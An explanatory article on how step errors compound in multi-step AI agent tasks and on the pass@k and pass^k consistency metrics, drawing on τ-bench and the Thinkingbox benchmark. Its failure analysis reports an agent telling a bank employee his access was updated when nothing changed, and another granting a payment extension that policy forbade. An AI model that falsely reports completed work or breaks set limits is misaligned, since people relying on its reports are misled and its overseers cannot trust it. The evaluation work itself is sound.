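# Error compounding and consistency metrics for multi-step agent tasks

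## How step errors multiply, and two ways to score repeated runs

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that works on a task over many steps, calling tools and reading the results. A tool is any outside program the model can use, such as a database search, a payment service or an email account. The software that connects the model to its tools is called the harness. Agents book travel, repair software and answer customers. Each step is a chance to go wrong, so even a low error rate per step can cause most long tasks to fail. This is called error compounding. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so an agent that completes a task on one try may fail the same task on the next. Consistency metrics measure that variation by running the same task repeatedly.

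A customer wants a refund for a kettle that arrived broken. The shop's agent might make ten tool calls: it finds her account, confirms her identity, opens the order, reads the delivery record, looks up the refund policy, checks that nobody has already refunded the order, fetches the payment method, issues the refund, closes the ticket and sends an email. Each call is a step, and one complete attempt from a fresh start is a run. The run succeeds end to end if the final result is right, which here means that the agent refunded the correct amount to the right card once. What the agent writes about its own work does not count. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers who test agents, gives the example of a booking agent that reports "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

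Ten steps was a realistic length in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems and found that 68% of the systems ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Reliability was the builders' biggest development problem, and they deliberately kept workflows short, giving up capability for control. Because step errors multiply, a shorter workflow is more likely to succeed, which helps explain that choice.

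### Multiplying over steps

Suppose the agent gets each step right with chance p, given that the earlier steps were right. This p is the per-step success rate. The first step goes right with chance p. In a share p of those cases the second goes right too, so both go right with chance p × p, and every further step brings in another factor of p. For a task of n steps that must all be right:

end-to-end success = p^n

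Reliability engineers call this product rule Lusser's law and apply it to machines whose parts must all work. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the ten-call refund succeeds about nine times in ten, but longer tasks succeed much less often.

| Per-step success rate | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

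Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that if each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps.

The formula can also be solved for the per-step success rate an agent needs. To finish n steps with probability s, the agent needs a per-step rate of s^(1/n). A 90% chance of finishing 100 steps requires a rate of 0.9^(1/100), or 99.895%, which is about one error in every 950 steps. When error rates are small, the chance of failure is roughly the number of steps times the error rate, so a 10% chance of failure over 100 steps corresponds to an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

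Solving for the number of steps gives n = ln(s) / ln(p). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. At a 50% chance of success, an agent with 99% step accuracy can complete about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% can complete about 693. A single-step test would show a gain of less than one percentage point, so a reader might conclude that progress had stalled even though the agent could complete tasks ten times longer.

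### Three assumptions, and what happens when they fail

The formula assumes that errors are independent, the error rate is the same at every step, and no error can be repaired. Sinha and colleagues make these simplifying assumptions to build intuition, and Wang and colleagues call the result only a baseline. All three assumptions fail in practice, and the failures don't all bias the result in the same direction.

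The independence assumption is easy to miss. Multiplying the chance of each step succeeding, given the steps before it, is always correct by the chain rule of probability. The assumption enters when p^n uses a value of p measured elsewhere, on steps tested in isolation or averaged over many runs. For example, suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps in 100-step tasks. The formula predicts that 36.6% of runs succeed. If every run contains exactly one error, none succeed, but if all the errors fall in one run out of every hundred, 99% succeed. Success is therefore higher than p^n when errors cluster in a few runs and lower when they are spread evenly. Clustering seems likelier, since an agent that has misread the refund policy will probably get several later steps wrong too.

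*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumption with chains of up to 20 linked subtasks on simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. Nineteen models attempted both the single subtasks and the chains. Multiplying each model's success rates on single subtasks predicts that 41.4% of runs on the 20-subtask chains should pass, but 74.4% did. The prediction was almost exactly right for chains of two subtasks, and the gap widened as the chains got longer.

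That gap is large, but it doesn't cleanly refute independence. The figures cover nine simulated worlds and leave out two whose longest chains no model ever passed. More important, the grader checked only the last subtask and the earlier results that later ones depended on, so a run could skip some intermediate work and still pass. The median successful run on the cleaned-up 20-subtask chains took only 14 calls. Wan and colleagues think selective grading and clustered errors both contribute, but they don't separate the two effects.

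The assumption of a constant rate is easier to relax, because steps that differ in difficulty can each have their own rate, and these can be multiplied together. Deciding whether the policy covers a broken kettle, for example, may be harder than reading an order. If nine steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 80% of the time, the whole refund succeeds 79% of the time, and the hard step causes nearly all of the failures. Using the average rate of the ten steps would give 81%, because the average always overestimates success when the steps differ. Rates can also change during a run. Success will be lower than the early steps suggest if the rate falls, and higher if the hard part comes first. Sinha and colleagues observed a falling rate in long chains of very simple steps, although models that reason at length before answering were not affected by their own earlier mistakes.

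Agents succeed more often when they can repair their errors. An agent that mistypes an order number and finds no order can notice the mistake and search again, with no harm to the run. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or unrecoverable. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of becoming unrecoverable. Without repair, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps (0.97^100). If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of repairing an existing error, the figure rises to about 60%.

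Those rates are invented for illustration, and real agents may repair much less. The same paper includes an analysis of 95 failed runs by teams of agents, annotated by a language model. In 72% of the runs, some message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Failed runs are a biased sample for measuring repair, since a run in which the agents fixed the error would often not have failed.

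### Scoring the same task many times

Three scores can be computed from s, the chance that one whole run of a particular task succeeds.

The simplest is pass@1, the average share of single runs that succeed. For one task with a known success rate, it equals s.

The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds. The chance that all k runs fail is (1 − s)^k, so pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k. The formula appears in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which uses unit tests to check programs written by models.

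The score pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k runs succeed, which is s^k. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for simulated customer service and estimated it from a few runs of each task.

When k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the single-run success rate, but they diverge quickly as k increases. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Over three runs, pass@3 is 1 − 0.3^3, or 97.3%, and pass^3 is 0.7^3, or 34.3%. Over eight runs, pass@8 rises to 99.99% and pass^8 falls to 5.8%. Both eight-run figures are accurate for the same agent and task, so someone could promote or criticize the agent by quoting only one.

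Which score to use depends on what happens to the bad attempts. Pass@k is right if a checker can pick out the good attempt and discard the rest. Code with thorough unit tests is the standard case. The agent writes eight versions, the tests reject seven, and those seven harm nobody. Without a checker, the user can only choose a version at random, which succeeds with probability s, the same 70% as before. If the checker sometimes approves bad code, the user's success rate is lower than pass@k.

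When every attempt takes effect, as with a refund, pass^k is the score to look at, and even a retry that seems harmless can do damage. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* gives an example of this.

 

The 2026 paper describes an agent that has to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment goes through, but the payment service returns an error. An agent that retries pays that coworker twice. The task's grader misses the mistake because it checks only who got paid and that each payment is $200. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, UndoBench, in which naive retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

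The choice of score can change how far apart models appear. When Wan and colleagues ran all 467 of their tasks five times per model, the 19 models scored between 85.4% and 92.3% on pass@5, but between 42.2% and 86.1% on pass^5. These scores are averages over many tasks, while the formula s^k holds only for a single task. An average pass^k also depends on how much success rates vary from task to task.

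A pass^8 of 5.8% is the chance that a shop which receives the same refund request eight times handles all eight correctly. It does not mean that 94% of customers get a botched refund. The relevant metric for a customer who asks once is pass@1, and her chance of a correct refund is still 70%.

Runs, like steps, may not be independent. *Bank-World*, a test of agents on banking work, includes this caveat about its own scores.

 

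*Bank-World* (2026) notes that pass^k can be read as the chance that k fresh attempts all succeed only if the attempts are independent and use the same task and set-up. A database outage that spoils all eight runs breaks this condition, and so does a model update halfway through the test. Shared causes of failure make runs succeed or fail together, which raises pass^k above s^k and lowers pass@k below the value its formula gives.

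### Two exponents that look alike

People often confuse p^n and s^k because both raise a success rate to a power, but n is the number of steps in one run and k is the number of separate runs of the whole task. An agent with a per-step success rate of 96.5% completes the ten-step refund 70% of the time, because 0.965^10 is about 0.70. It completes eight such refunds in a row 5.8% of the time, because 0.70^8 is about 0.058. Under the baseline assumptions, this is also the probability of getting 80 consecutive steps right.

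Unlike repeated runs, the steps in a run share a history. An error at step three can affect step seven, and step seven may also correct it. Each run starts afresh, so nothing learned or broken in one should carry over to the next. A pass^8 score therefore doesn't measure how the agent would do on a task eight times as long. Testers can also observe s directly by counting finished tasks, whereas a p calculated as the tenth root of 70% depends on the three assumptions behind it.

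### Counting in nines

Engineers count very high success rates in nines. One nine is 90%, two nines are 99%, three nines are 99.9%, and each additional nine divides the failure rate by ten. A success rate s has −log10(1 − s) nines, so 99.5% is about 2.3 nines. An agent with four nines on refunds would fail one run in 10,000.

Counting in nines makes it easy to multiply over steps mentally. As long as failures stay rare, a task with ten times as many steps loses one nine. Three nines per step become two over ten steps and one over a hundred, as the bottom row of the table shows, but the shortcut no longer works at a thousand steps. Google's engineers use a similar rule for online services, which *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) calls the "rule of the extra 9". A service that aims for four nines of availability, or about 53 minutes of downtime a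 year, needs five nines from each system it cannot work without. The extra nine is needed because a typical service has five to ten such systems, and its own faults also use up some of the allowed downtime.

If three copies of some data are each available 99.9% of the time, the data should in theory have nine nines of availability, because all three copies must fail at once to make it unavailable. This calculation, 1 − 0.001^3, is the pass@3 formula. It holds only if the copies share no cause of failure, and Treynor and colleagues warn that in the real world the correlation is never zero. The true figure is much better than three nines but nowhere close to nine. The same warning applies to pass@k, because runs of one agent share a model, a harness and a set of instructions, and so can fail together in many ways.

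## τ-bench, the customer-service test that introduced pass^k

Researchers first scored repeated attempts on code generation, where one correct program is enough. In 2019, Kulal and colleagues used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* adopted the metric in 2021 to test Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on the 164 hand-written problems in HumanEval. Each problem asks for a short Python function, and an attempt is correct if it passes all of that problem's unit tests, of which there are 7.7 on average. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each.

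Pass@k suits code generation because unit tests can discard the bad programs, and the OpenAI researchers found that most of the gain from repeated attempts depended on having those tests. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to pick from 100 attempts. When they instead picked the attempt whose words had the highest average probability under the model, it solved only 44.5%.

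Pass@k also rewards variety, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and for one smaller version of Codex the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for a hundred. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds wants it to behave consistently instead.

### A customer, a policy and a database

Yao and colleagues at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, designed τ-bench for jobs where every attempt counts, including the bad ones. A language model plays the customer. It receives private instructions about who the customer is and what she wants, then exchanges ordinary messages with the agent. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools that read and change a database. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks, set in a shop with 1,000 orders, and 50 airline tasks, set in a company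 with 2,000 reservations.

The policies contain rules that a new employee would have to look up. A retail customer who exchanges an item must take a different option of the same product. An airline agent may give a certificate for a delayed flight only after changing or cancelling the reservation. If the customer asks for something the policy forbids, the right response may be to leave the database unchanged.

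When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the final state that the task's author marked as correct. It also checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required. This grading takes little effort and applies the same standard to every run, which matters because the test repeats every task. But the comparison cannot detect that an agent skipped a required confirmation if it still made the right change, and it fails an agent that reaches an acceptable result the author didn't think of.

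### Scores in 2024 and 2026

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in mid-2024, completed 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks in single runs. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25%.

Raising 61.2% to the eighth power gives only 2%, which would be the pass^8 score if every task were equally hard. But tasks vary in difficulty, and an agent that nearly always solves the easy ones will pass many of them eight times out of eight. In results from the *tau bench* code repository, GPT-4o scored 42.0% on airline tasks in single runs and 20.0% on pass^4, although 0.42^4 is 3.1%. If runs are independent, the average pass^k for a whole benchmark must lie between the single-run score raised to the power k and the single-run score itself. It is lowest when all tasks are equally hard and highest when the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the others.

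*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025), the successor to τ-bench, kept the retail and airline domains and added telecom support, in which the customer has tools too. For example, the agent can turn on roaming from the company's side, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode on her phone, so the agent has to talk her through it. GPT-4.1 completed 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. When the researchers removed the customer and gave the agent all of the customer's tools, its telecom score rose by 18 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 49% on both telecom and airline tasks in single runs, but its pass^k fell faster on telecom as k increased.

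Those models are now old. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* leaderboard with 99.3% and its *Tau2 Retail* leaderboard with 91.9%. Claude Fable 5 leads a newer leaderboard for airline tasks, *tau2 bench airline*, with 80.2%.

These scores come from single runs, but the two limits give a range for pass^8. In telecom, a score of 99.3% means pass^8 must be at least 94.5%, so repeated runs would add little. In retail, pass^8 could be anywhere from 51% to 92%, and in airline from 17% to 80%. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with airline bookings would still need the repeated runs.

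In 2026 Sierra also added banking tasks, where the agent has to find the relevant rules in 698 documents before it acts. GPT-5.2, the best model in Sierra's announcement of τ³-bench, completed about 25% of them, and only 40% even when given the right documents. Some lower-scoring models were much more consistent across repeated runs than models that scored higher. By October, according to LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page, Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 had reached 38.1%.

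### Estimating pass^k from a handful of runs

The formulas s^k and 1 − (1 − s)^k need the true success rate s, which nobody can observe. A tester can only run the task n times and count the successes, c. The obvious shortcut is to use c/n in place of s. Yao and colleagues instead count sets of runs. There are C(n,k) ways to pick k runs out of n, and C(c,k) of those sets contain only successes, so:

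pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

The estimator for pass@k, which OpenAI's researchers used with 200 samples per problem, works the same way. It counts the sets that contain only failures and subtracts their share from one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

Both estimators are correct on average. For pass^k, this is because any k of the n runs are independent, so the chance that they all succeeded is s^k. The estimator is the fraction of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded, so its expected value is also s^k. The shortcut (c/n)^k is too high on average when k is greater than one, because overestimating s raises the result more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

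An estimator that is right on average can still be far off when there are few runs. Suppose an agent attempts one refund task ten times and succeeds eight times. There are 45 ways to pick eight of the ten runs, and only one leaves out both failures, so the estimator gives a pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%. The shortcut gives 0.8^8, or 16.8%, from the same runs.

It is tempting to conclude that the estimator is broken. Suppose, though, that the agent's true success rate really is 80%, so that the true pass^8 is 16.8%, and imagine many testers each doing ten runs:

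| Successes in 10 runs | Estimated pass^8 | Share of testers who get this result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 0% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 30.2% |
| 9 | 20% | 26.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 10.7% |

Multiplying each estimate by its share of testers and adding the results gives 16.8%, the correct value. But almost two thirds of that average comes from the one tester in nine who saw ten successes and reported perfect consistency. The standard deviation of the estimate is 30 percentage points, nearly twice the quantity being estimated. The shortcut gives the right answer for testers who saw exactly eight successes, but it would average 28.7% over all the testers, so it is systematically too high.

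The result for a single task is best reported as "eight out of ten". A standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 44% to 97%, so pass^8 could be anywhere between 0.2% and 82%. More runs help a great deal. With 80 successes in 100 runs, the estimator gives 15.6%, close to the shortcut's 16.8%.

Averaging over tasks also reduces the noise. If each of the 115 retail tasks had a success rate of 80% and a tester ran each one ten times, the standard deviation of the benchmark's pass^8 would be about 2.8 points. For the 50 airline tasks, it would be about 4.2 points. The overall score can therefore be usable even when the scores for individual tasks are nearly worthless. Barres and colleagues ran each task four times, so every task's pass^4 was either 0% or 100%, and only the average is very informative.

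### The simulated customer makes mistakes

Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1.0. The agent therefore almost always chose the most likely next word, while the customer phrased the same request differently each time. Much of the variation between runs presumably started with the customer.

Whether that is a flaw depends on what the score is for. Real customers word refund requests differently, and a shop needs an agent that can handle all the variations. On this reading, pass^k measures consistency across conversations about the same problem, which is more useful to the shop than consistency on identical text. However, a low pass^k doesn't prove that the agent itself behaves randomly.

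The objection is stronger when the simulated customer makes a mistake, such as asking for something that contradicts its instructions. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both roles. The customer made some error in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. Most of the errors did no harm, but they made the task impossible to complete in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. The telecom customer made fewer errors because its tools report the actual state of a simulated phone, which leaves less for the model to make up.

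Errors of this size could lower pass^k far more than a single-run score. If the customer ruins 12% of retail runs at random, a flawless agent scores 88% on single runs but only 36% on pass^8. If the ruined runs are concentrated in a few badly written tasks, pass^8 stays closer to 88%. These error rates come from small samples and an older model, and they can't apply to every current test, because an agent could hardly score 99.3% on telecom tasks if 6% of the conversations were still impossible.

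An agent's success also depends on the kind of customer. In the telecom tests, agents tended to do better with a customer described as comfortable with phones than with an anxious one who knew little about them. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) varied the customer's personality and found a task that the agent passed 50% of the time with one personality and 100% with another. They ran only 19 simulations across five tasks, too few to make the exact gap reliable.

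### Wrong answer keys and vague instructions

An agent can also fail because the task is wrong. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed runs, traced four to faulty tasks, and fixed those tasks, but many more faults remained. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every task by hand and estimated that task errors limited any agent's score to roughly 70% in airline and 92% in retail.

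Some of the answer keys broke the benchmark's policies. One retail key exchanged an item for the identical item. One airline key required a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy forbade it because the customer did not want to change or cancel. Another accepted a booking with no checked bags but rejected the equally valid booking with three free bags. The instructions for 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks lacked necessary detail. In one case, the customer was to pay with "the credit card", but two cards were on file and the grader accepted only one.

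A wrong key lowers pass^1 and pass^8 by the same amount, because a correct agent fails the task every time. An ambiguous instruction can lower pass^8 much more, which looks like inconsistency in the agent. If the agent picks between the two cards at random, the task scores 50% on pass^1 but only 0.4% on pass^8, and making the agent more reliable would not fix this.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys, filled in the missing details and tested three models on both versions, averaging three runs:

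| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks after the faults were fixed, so the faults had put the models in the wrong order as well as lowering every model's score. Clearer instructions may also have made some tasks easier, so some of the improvement may not come from removing unfair failures.

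The highest score on LLM Stats' *TAU-bench Airline*, which covers the original tasks, is 70.0%, equal to the estimated ceiling. A reader who didn't know about the faults might take this score for the limit of what agents can do. Princeton's page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known faults, and the Princeton group uses the other 26 for its main results on repeated runs. The group also removed one type of agent from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because the examples in that agent's instructions included tasks from the test.

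Sierra released more than 75 task fixes with τ³-bench in March 2026, drawing on the Amazon audit and corrections from outside contributors, including Anthropic. According to the *tau2 bench* repository, the fixes removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, dropped impossible constraints and added missing fallback behavior. Sierra did not change the tasks in the 2024 repository, and Future AGI's *tau bench explained* quotes a warning now posted there that they "are not updated". Airline scores from the old and corrected tasks are not comparable, even when both are labeled τ-bench.

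## Thinkingbox, where each business task was run twenty times

In August 2026 Microsoft released Thinkingbox, a benchmark built with the data company Toloka. Each model attempts all 507 business tasks twenty times, for a total of 10,140 runs, whereas the τ²-Bench researchers ran each task only four times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) estimates that the full set of runs cost about $870 for GPT-5.4 and $3,200 for Claude Opus 5, which helps explain why few benchmarks repeat tasks so often.

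The tasks are set in five fictional companies: an online shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, a digital bank and a consulting firm. At the bank and the consulting firm, the agent works on the internal help desk. The researchers started from confidential support cases and rewrote them with invented people and records. They don't claim the tasks are a representative sample of office work. Each company has about 100 tasks and a policy of 945 to 3,684 words. An average task takes four to nine actions.

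Before each run, the software restores the same starting records in a fresh copy of the company's systems, so one run cannot affect the next. Afterward, as in τ-bench, a program compares the database with the required final state. The run fails if a record is missing, a value is wrong or the agent made an unwanted extra change, but the agent may make its calls in any order. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks one point in the agent's closing message, such as whether the agent avoided revealing a hotel's confidential classification. The other 477 tasks lack this check, so an agent can tell the customer something false and still pass.

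### A request for a quiet room

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a task in which a hotel guest asks for a quiet room for his upcoming booking. The booking has no special requests on it, and a support ticket about the same matter already exists. The agent must add the request to the booking, mark the existing ticket as solved with the right resolution, and make clear in its reply that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room.

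In one successful run, GPT-5.4 searched the policy twice and found that quiet rooms are free of charge but depend on availability. It asked the guest for his booking reference and email address, which the simulated guest gives only when asked. Four more calls fetched the booking, the guest's profile, his support account and the open ticket. The agent then added the request to the booking, updated the ticket and told the guest that the hotel would do its best.

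An agent that opened a second ticket would fail, because the database would contain an extra record. An agent that told the guest everything was arranged but never changed the booking would also fail.

### Four models, three rankings

Li and colleagues tested 18 models. These are the results for four of the strongest:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20, as published | Tasks solved 0 of 20 times | Tasks solved 20 of 20 times |
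|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 106 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 45 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 147 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 31 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5 leads on single runs and on pass^20 but comes ninth of the 18 models on pass@20. GPT-6 Astra is fifth on single runs, second on pass^20 and eleventh on pass@20. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is first on pass@20 and sixth on the other two scores.

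GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than a point apart on single runs, but Astra is much more consistent. It gave the same result all twenty times on 378 tasks and a mixture of successes and failures on 129, while Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408. A company that can check each result and discard the bad ones would do better with Kimi-K3. If every action takes effect immediately, Astra is the better choice, especially if the company can identify the kinds of task it always solves and give it only those.

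An agent can also be consistent by making the same mistake every time. Opus 5 failed 106 tasks in all twenty runs. Most of these tasks are possible, because Kimi-K3 failed only 31 tasks every time and so must have solved at least 75 of the 106 at least once. Some could still have wrong answer keys, as some τ-bench tasks did, and a wrong key could occasionally reward a model that happens to make the matching mistake.

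The simulated customer may account for some of GPT-5.4's inconsistency. Li and colleagues used two language models to look for customer replies that contradicted the available facts or made unsupported claims that mattered to the task. The two models flagged 10.4% of the replies in GPT-5.4's conversations and 1.7% in those of Opus 5. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of flags from all the tested models' conversations, and a flagged reply doesn't necessarily spoil a run. But as in τ-bench, even rare customer errors lower pass^k. If they ruined 2% of runs at random, a flawless agent's pass^20 would be 67%.

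### Why pass^20 is not 0.03%

Claude Opus 5 succeeds in 66.5% of its runs, and it solved 241 tasks all twenty times. If every task had a 66.5% success rate, the chance of twenty successes in a row would be 0.665^20, or about 0.03%, and Opus 5 would probably not have solved any task all twenty times. It solved 241 because its success rate varies from task to task, which also explains GPT-4o's scores on τ-bench.

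An example with two tasks shows the effect. Suppose an agent handles refunds correctly 95% of the time and exchanges 38% of the time. Its average success rate is 66.5%, the same as Opus 5's. It gets twenty refunds in a row right 35.8% of the time and twenty exchanges almost never, so its average pass^20 is 17.9%. That is about 600 times what it would be if the agent succeeded 66.5% of the time on both tasks.

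Two tasks are also enough to prove the lower limit given earlier for τ-bench, that the average of p^k is never below the average of p raised to the power k. Write their success rates as m + d and m − d, where m is the average and d is the distance of each rate from it. For two runs, the average pass^2 is:

((m + d)² + (m − d)²) / 2 = m² + d²

This exceeds m² by d², which is never negative. For larger k, multiplying out the brackets gives m^k plus terms containing powers of d. The terms with odd powers cancel, because they are positive for one task and negative for the other, and the terms with even powers are never negative. The average is therefore at least m^k, and equals it only if k is 1 or the two tasks are equally hard.

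By Jensen's inequality, the same holds for any number of tasks in any proportions, because the graph of p^k curves upward. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its work and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 35%. Squaring that gives 12.25%, but the true average pass^2 is 19%.

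The task mix also explains why a graph of pass^k often falls steeply at first and then levels off. The early runs eliminate the tasks that the agent solves only some of the time. What remains are tasks that it solves almost every time, and the height of the flat part is roughly their share of the benchmark. The agent has not become more reliable along the way. Nor does a flat curve prove that the remaining tasks are perfectly safe. An agent with a 99% success rate on a task will pass twenty runs in a row 82% of the time, but 200 in a row only 13% of the time. (A similar mixture of easy and hard tasks affects graphs of success against task length.)

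Milletarì and Kundu separate the variation in an agent's results into differences between tasks and differences between runs of the same task. By their method, the margins of error that Li and colleagues published imply that differences between tasks account for about 80% of the variation for Opus 5, but only about half for Kimi-K3. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found 78% for an agent that used Sonnet, another Anthropic model, on 87 different tasks. That agent passed 19.3% of single runs and passed all five runs in 13.8% of five-run sequences, compared with the 0.03% (0.193^5) expected if every run had an independent 19.3% chance of passing.

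A benchmark's pass^k therefore depends heavily on which tasks its designers chose. If Microsoft added 100 tasks that Opus 5 always solves, the share of tasks it solved every time would rise from 47.5% to 56.2% with no change in the agent. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, more runs can't correct an unrepresentative selection of tasks. A company with a different mix of work would probably get a different score.

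### Two numbers called pass^20

GPT-5.4 solved 128 of the 507 tasks (25.2%) in all twenty runs. The published pass^20 is higher, at 30.62%, because it averages the plug-in estimate (c/n)^k, the shortcut from the τ-bench discussion, over all tasks.

A task that GPT-5.4 solved in 19 of 20 runs adds nothing to the plain share of tasks solved all twenty times, but it adds 0.95^20, or 0.36 of a task, to the plug-in estimate. A task solved 18 times adds 0.12. GPT-5.4 had mixed results on 334 tasks, which together add about 27 tasks to the estimate. The difference is clearest for Grok-4.3, which has a published pass^20 of 0.72% even though it solved no task all twenty times.

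Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimate because the plain share treats a task solved 19 times the same as a task never solved, and so doesn't distinguish between the weaker models. That is a reasonable aim, but the plug-in estimate has a large upward bias here. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 95%, its true pass^20 is 36%, while the plug-in estimate from twenty runs averages 52%. With exactly twenty runs, the plain share equals the unbiased estimator that Yao and colleagues introduced.

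Microsoft's earlier account of the benchmark used the plain share and gave GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 25.25%, so someone comparing the two documents might think the model had improved. The newer table also seems to mix the two methods. The 47.53% for Opus 5 is 241 divided by 507, but Opus 5 had mixed results on another 160 tasks, so a plug-in estimate would be higher. On the plain share, Opus 5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 47.5% to 45.6%, or ten tasks. That lead is too small to name a winner because each score has a margin of error of about four points.

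### How the failed runs went wrong

Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs of 14 models into four categories. On average, 79.9% of the failures involved a tool error, an unsuccessful lookup or an unmet condition that the agent didn't recover from. The agent changed the records incorrectly in another 10.3%, only partly resolved the customer's request in 7.0%, and never attempted a necessary change in 2.9%.

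In one failed run, a bank employee named Daniel had been promoted and wanted to edit records in a program where he had read-only access. The agent confirmed that his new role allowed it and tried to grant the permission in the access system, which returned an error indicating that Daniel already had access. The agent should have removed the old permission, granted the new one and recorded the change in a ticket. It did none of this but told Daniel that it had updated his access.

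The 79.9% probably overstates how often tool errors caused the failures. The researchers checked for tool errors first and assigned each run to the first category that fitted, so a run with both an unrecovered tool error and a policy mistake counts only as a tool failure. Tool errors are also common in runs that succeed. Opus 5 averaged 1.7 per run and still passed two thirds of its runs.

Car insurance shows a different pattern, with tool errors in 51% of failures and wrong changes in 30%. In one case, every tool call worked, but the agent granted a customer a third payment extension after seeing that she had already received two in a year, the most her policy tier allowed.

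Of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 81% ended with an ordinary closing message after the agent had made at least one call meant to change the records. In 67%, the last tool result also contained no error. The agent's closing message is therefore a poor guide to which attempt worked, which limits the practical value of a high pass@20.

Every failure counts the same in the grading, however minor. In one run, a customer asked about the ticket for her missing parcel, and the agent found the ticket and reported its status correctly. The run still failed because the policy also required the agent to put the ticket on hold. So a pass^20 of 47.5% does not mean that failures on the other tasks would seriously harm customers.

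### Training on similar tasks

Thinkingbox can also be used to train models, because a program checks whether each run passed. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times and is trained to make the choices from its successful attempts more often. Li and colleagues trained three of Alibaba's Qwen models on tasks that were not among the 507. They mostly chose tasks that a model solved some of the time, because the training needs both successful and failed attempts to compare.

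Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, improved the most relative to its size, from 5.7% to 13.3% on single runs. The strongest model, Qwen3.8-27B, rose from 51.7% to 60.8% after training on 187 tasks, which put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3. Its score rose by 14.5 points at the bank's help desk but by only 3.9 points in retail.

Li and colleagues report only single-run scores for the trained models, so it isn't clear whether training made them more consistent. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B solved 453 tasks at least once but only 38 in all twenty runs, so it had plenty of room to improve. But a higher single-run score may not do much to raise the chance of succeeding in all twenty runs. If training lifts a task's success rate from 50% to 70%, its pass@1 rises by 20 points, while its pass^20 rises from practically zero to 0.08%. Pass^20 rises noticeably only when success rates get well above 90%.

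### Why some benchmarks show a much smaller drop

Wan and colleagues found that on APIFlow-Bench, the test of linked subtasks on simulated web services, the leading models lost only 1.8 to 3.8 points between pass^1 and pass^5, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 26.3.

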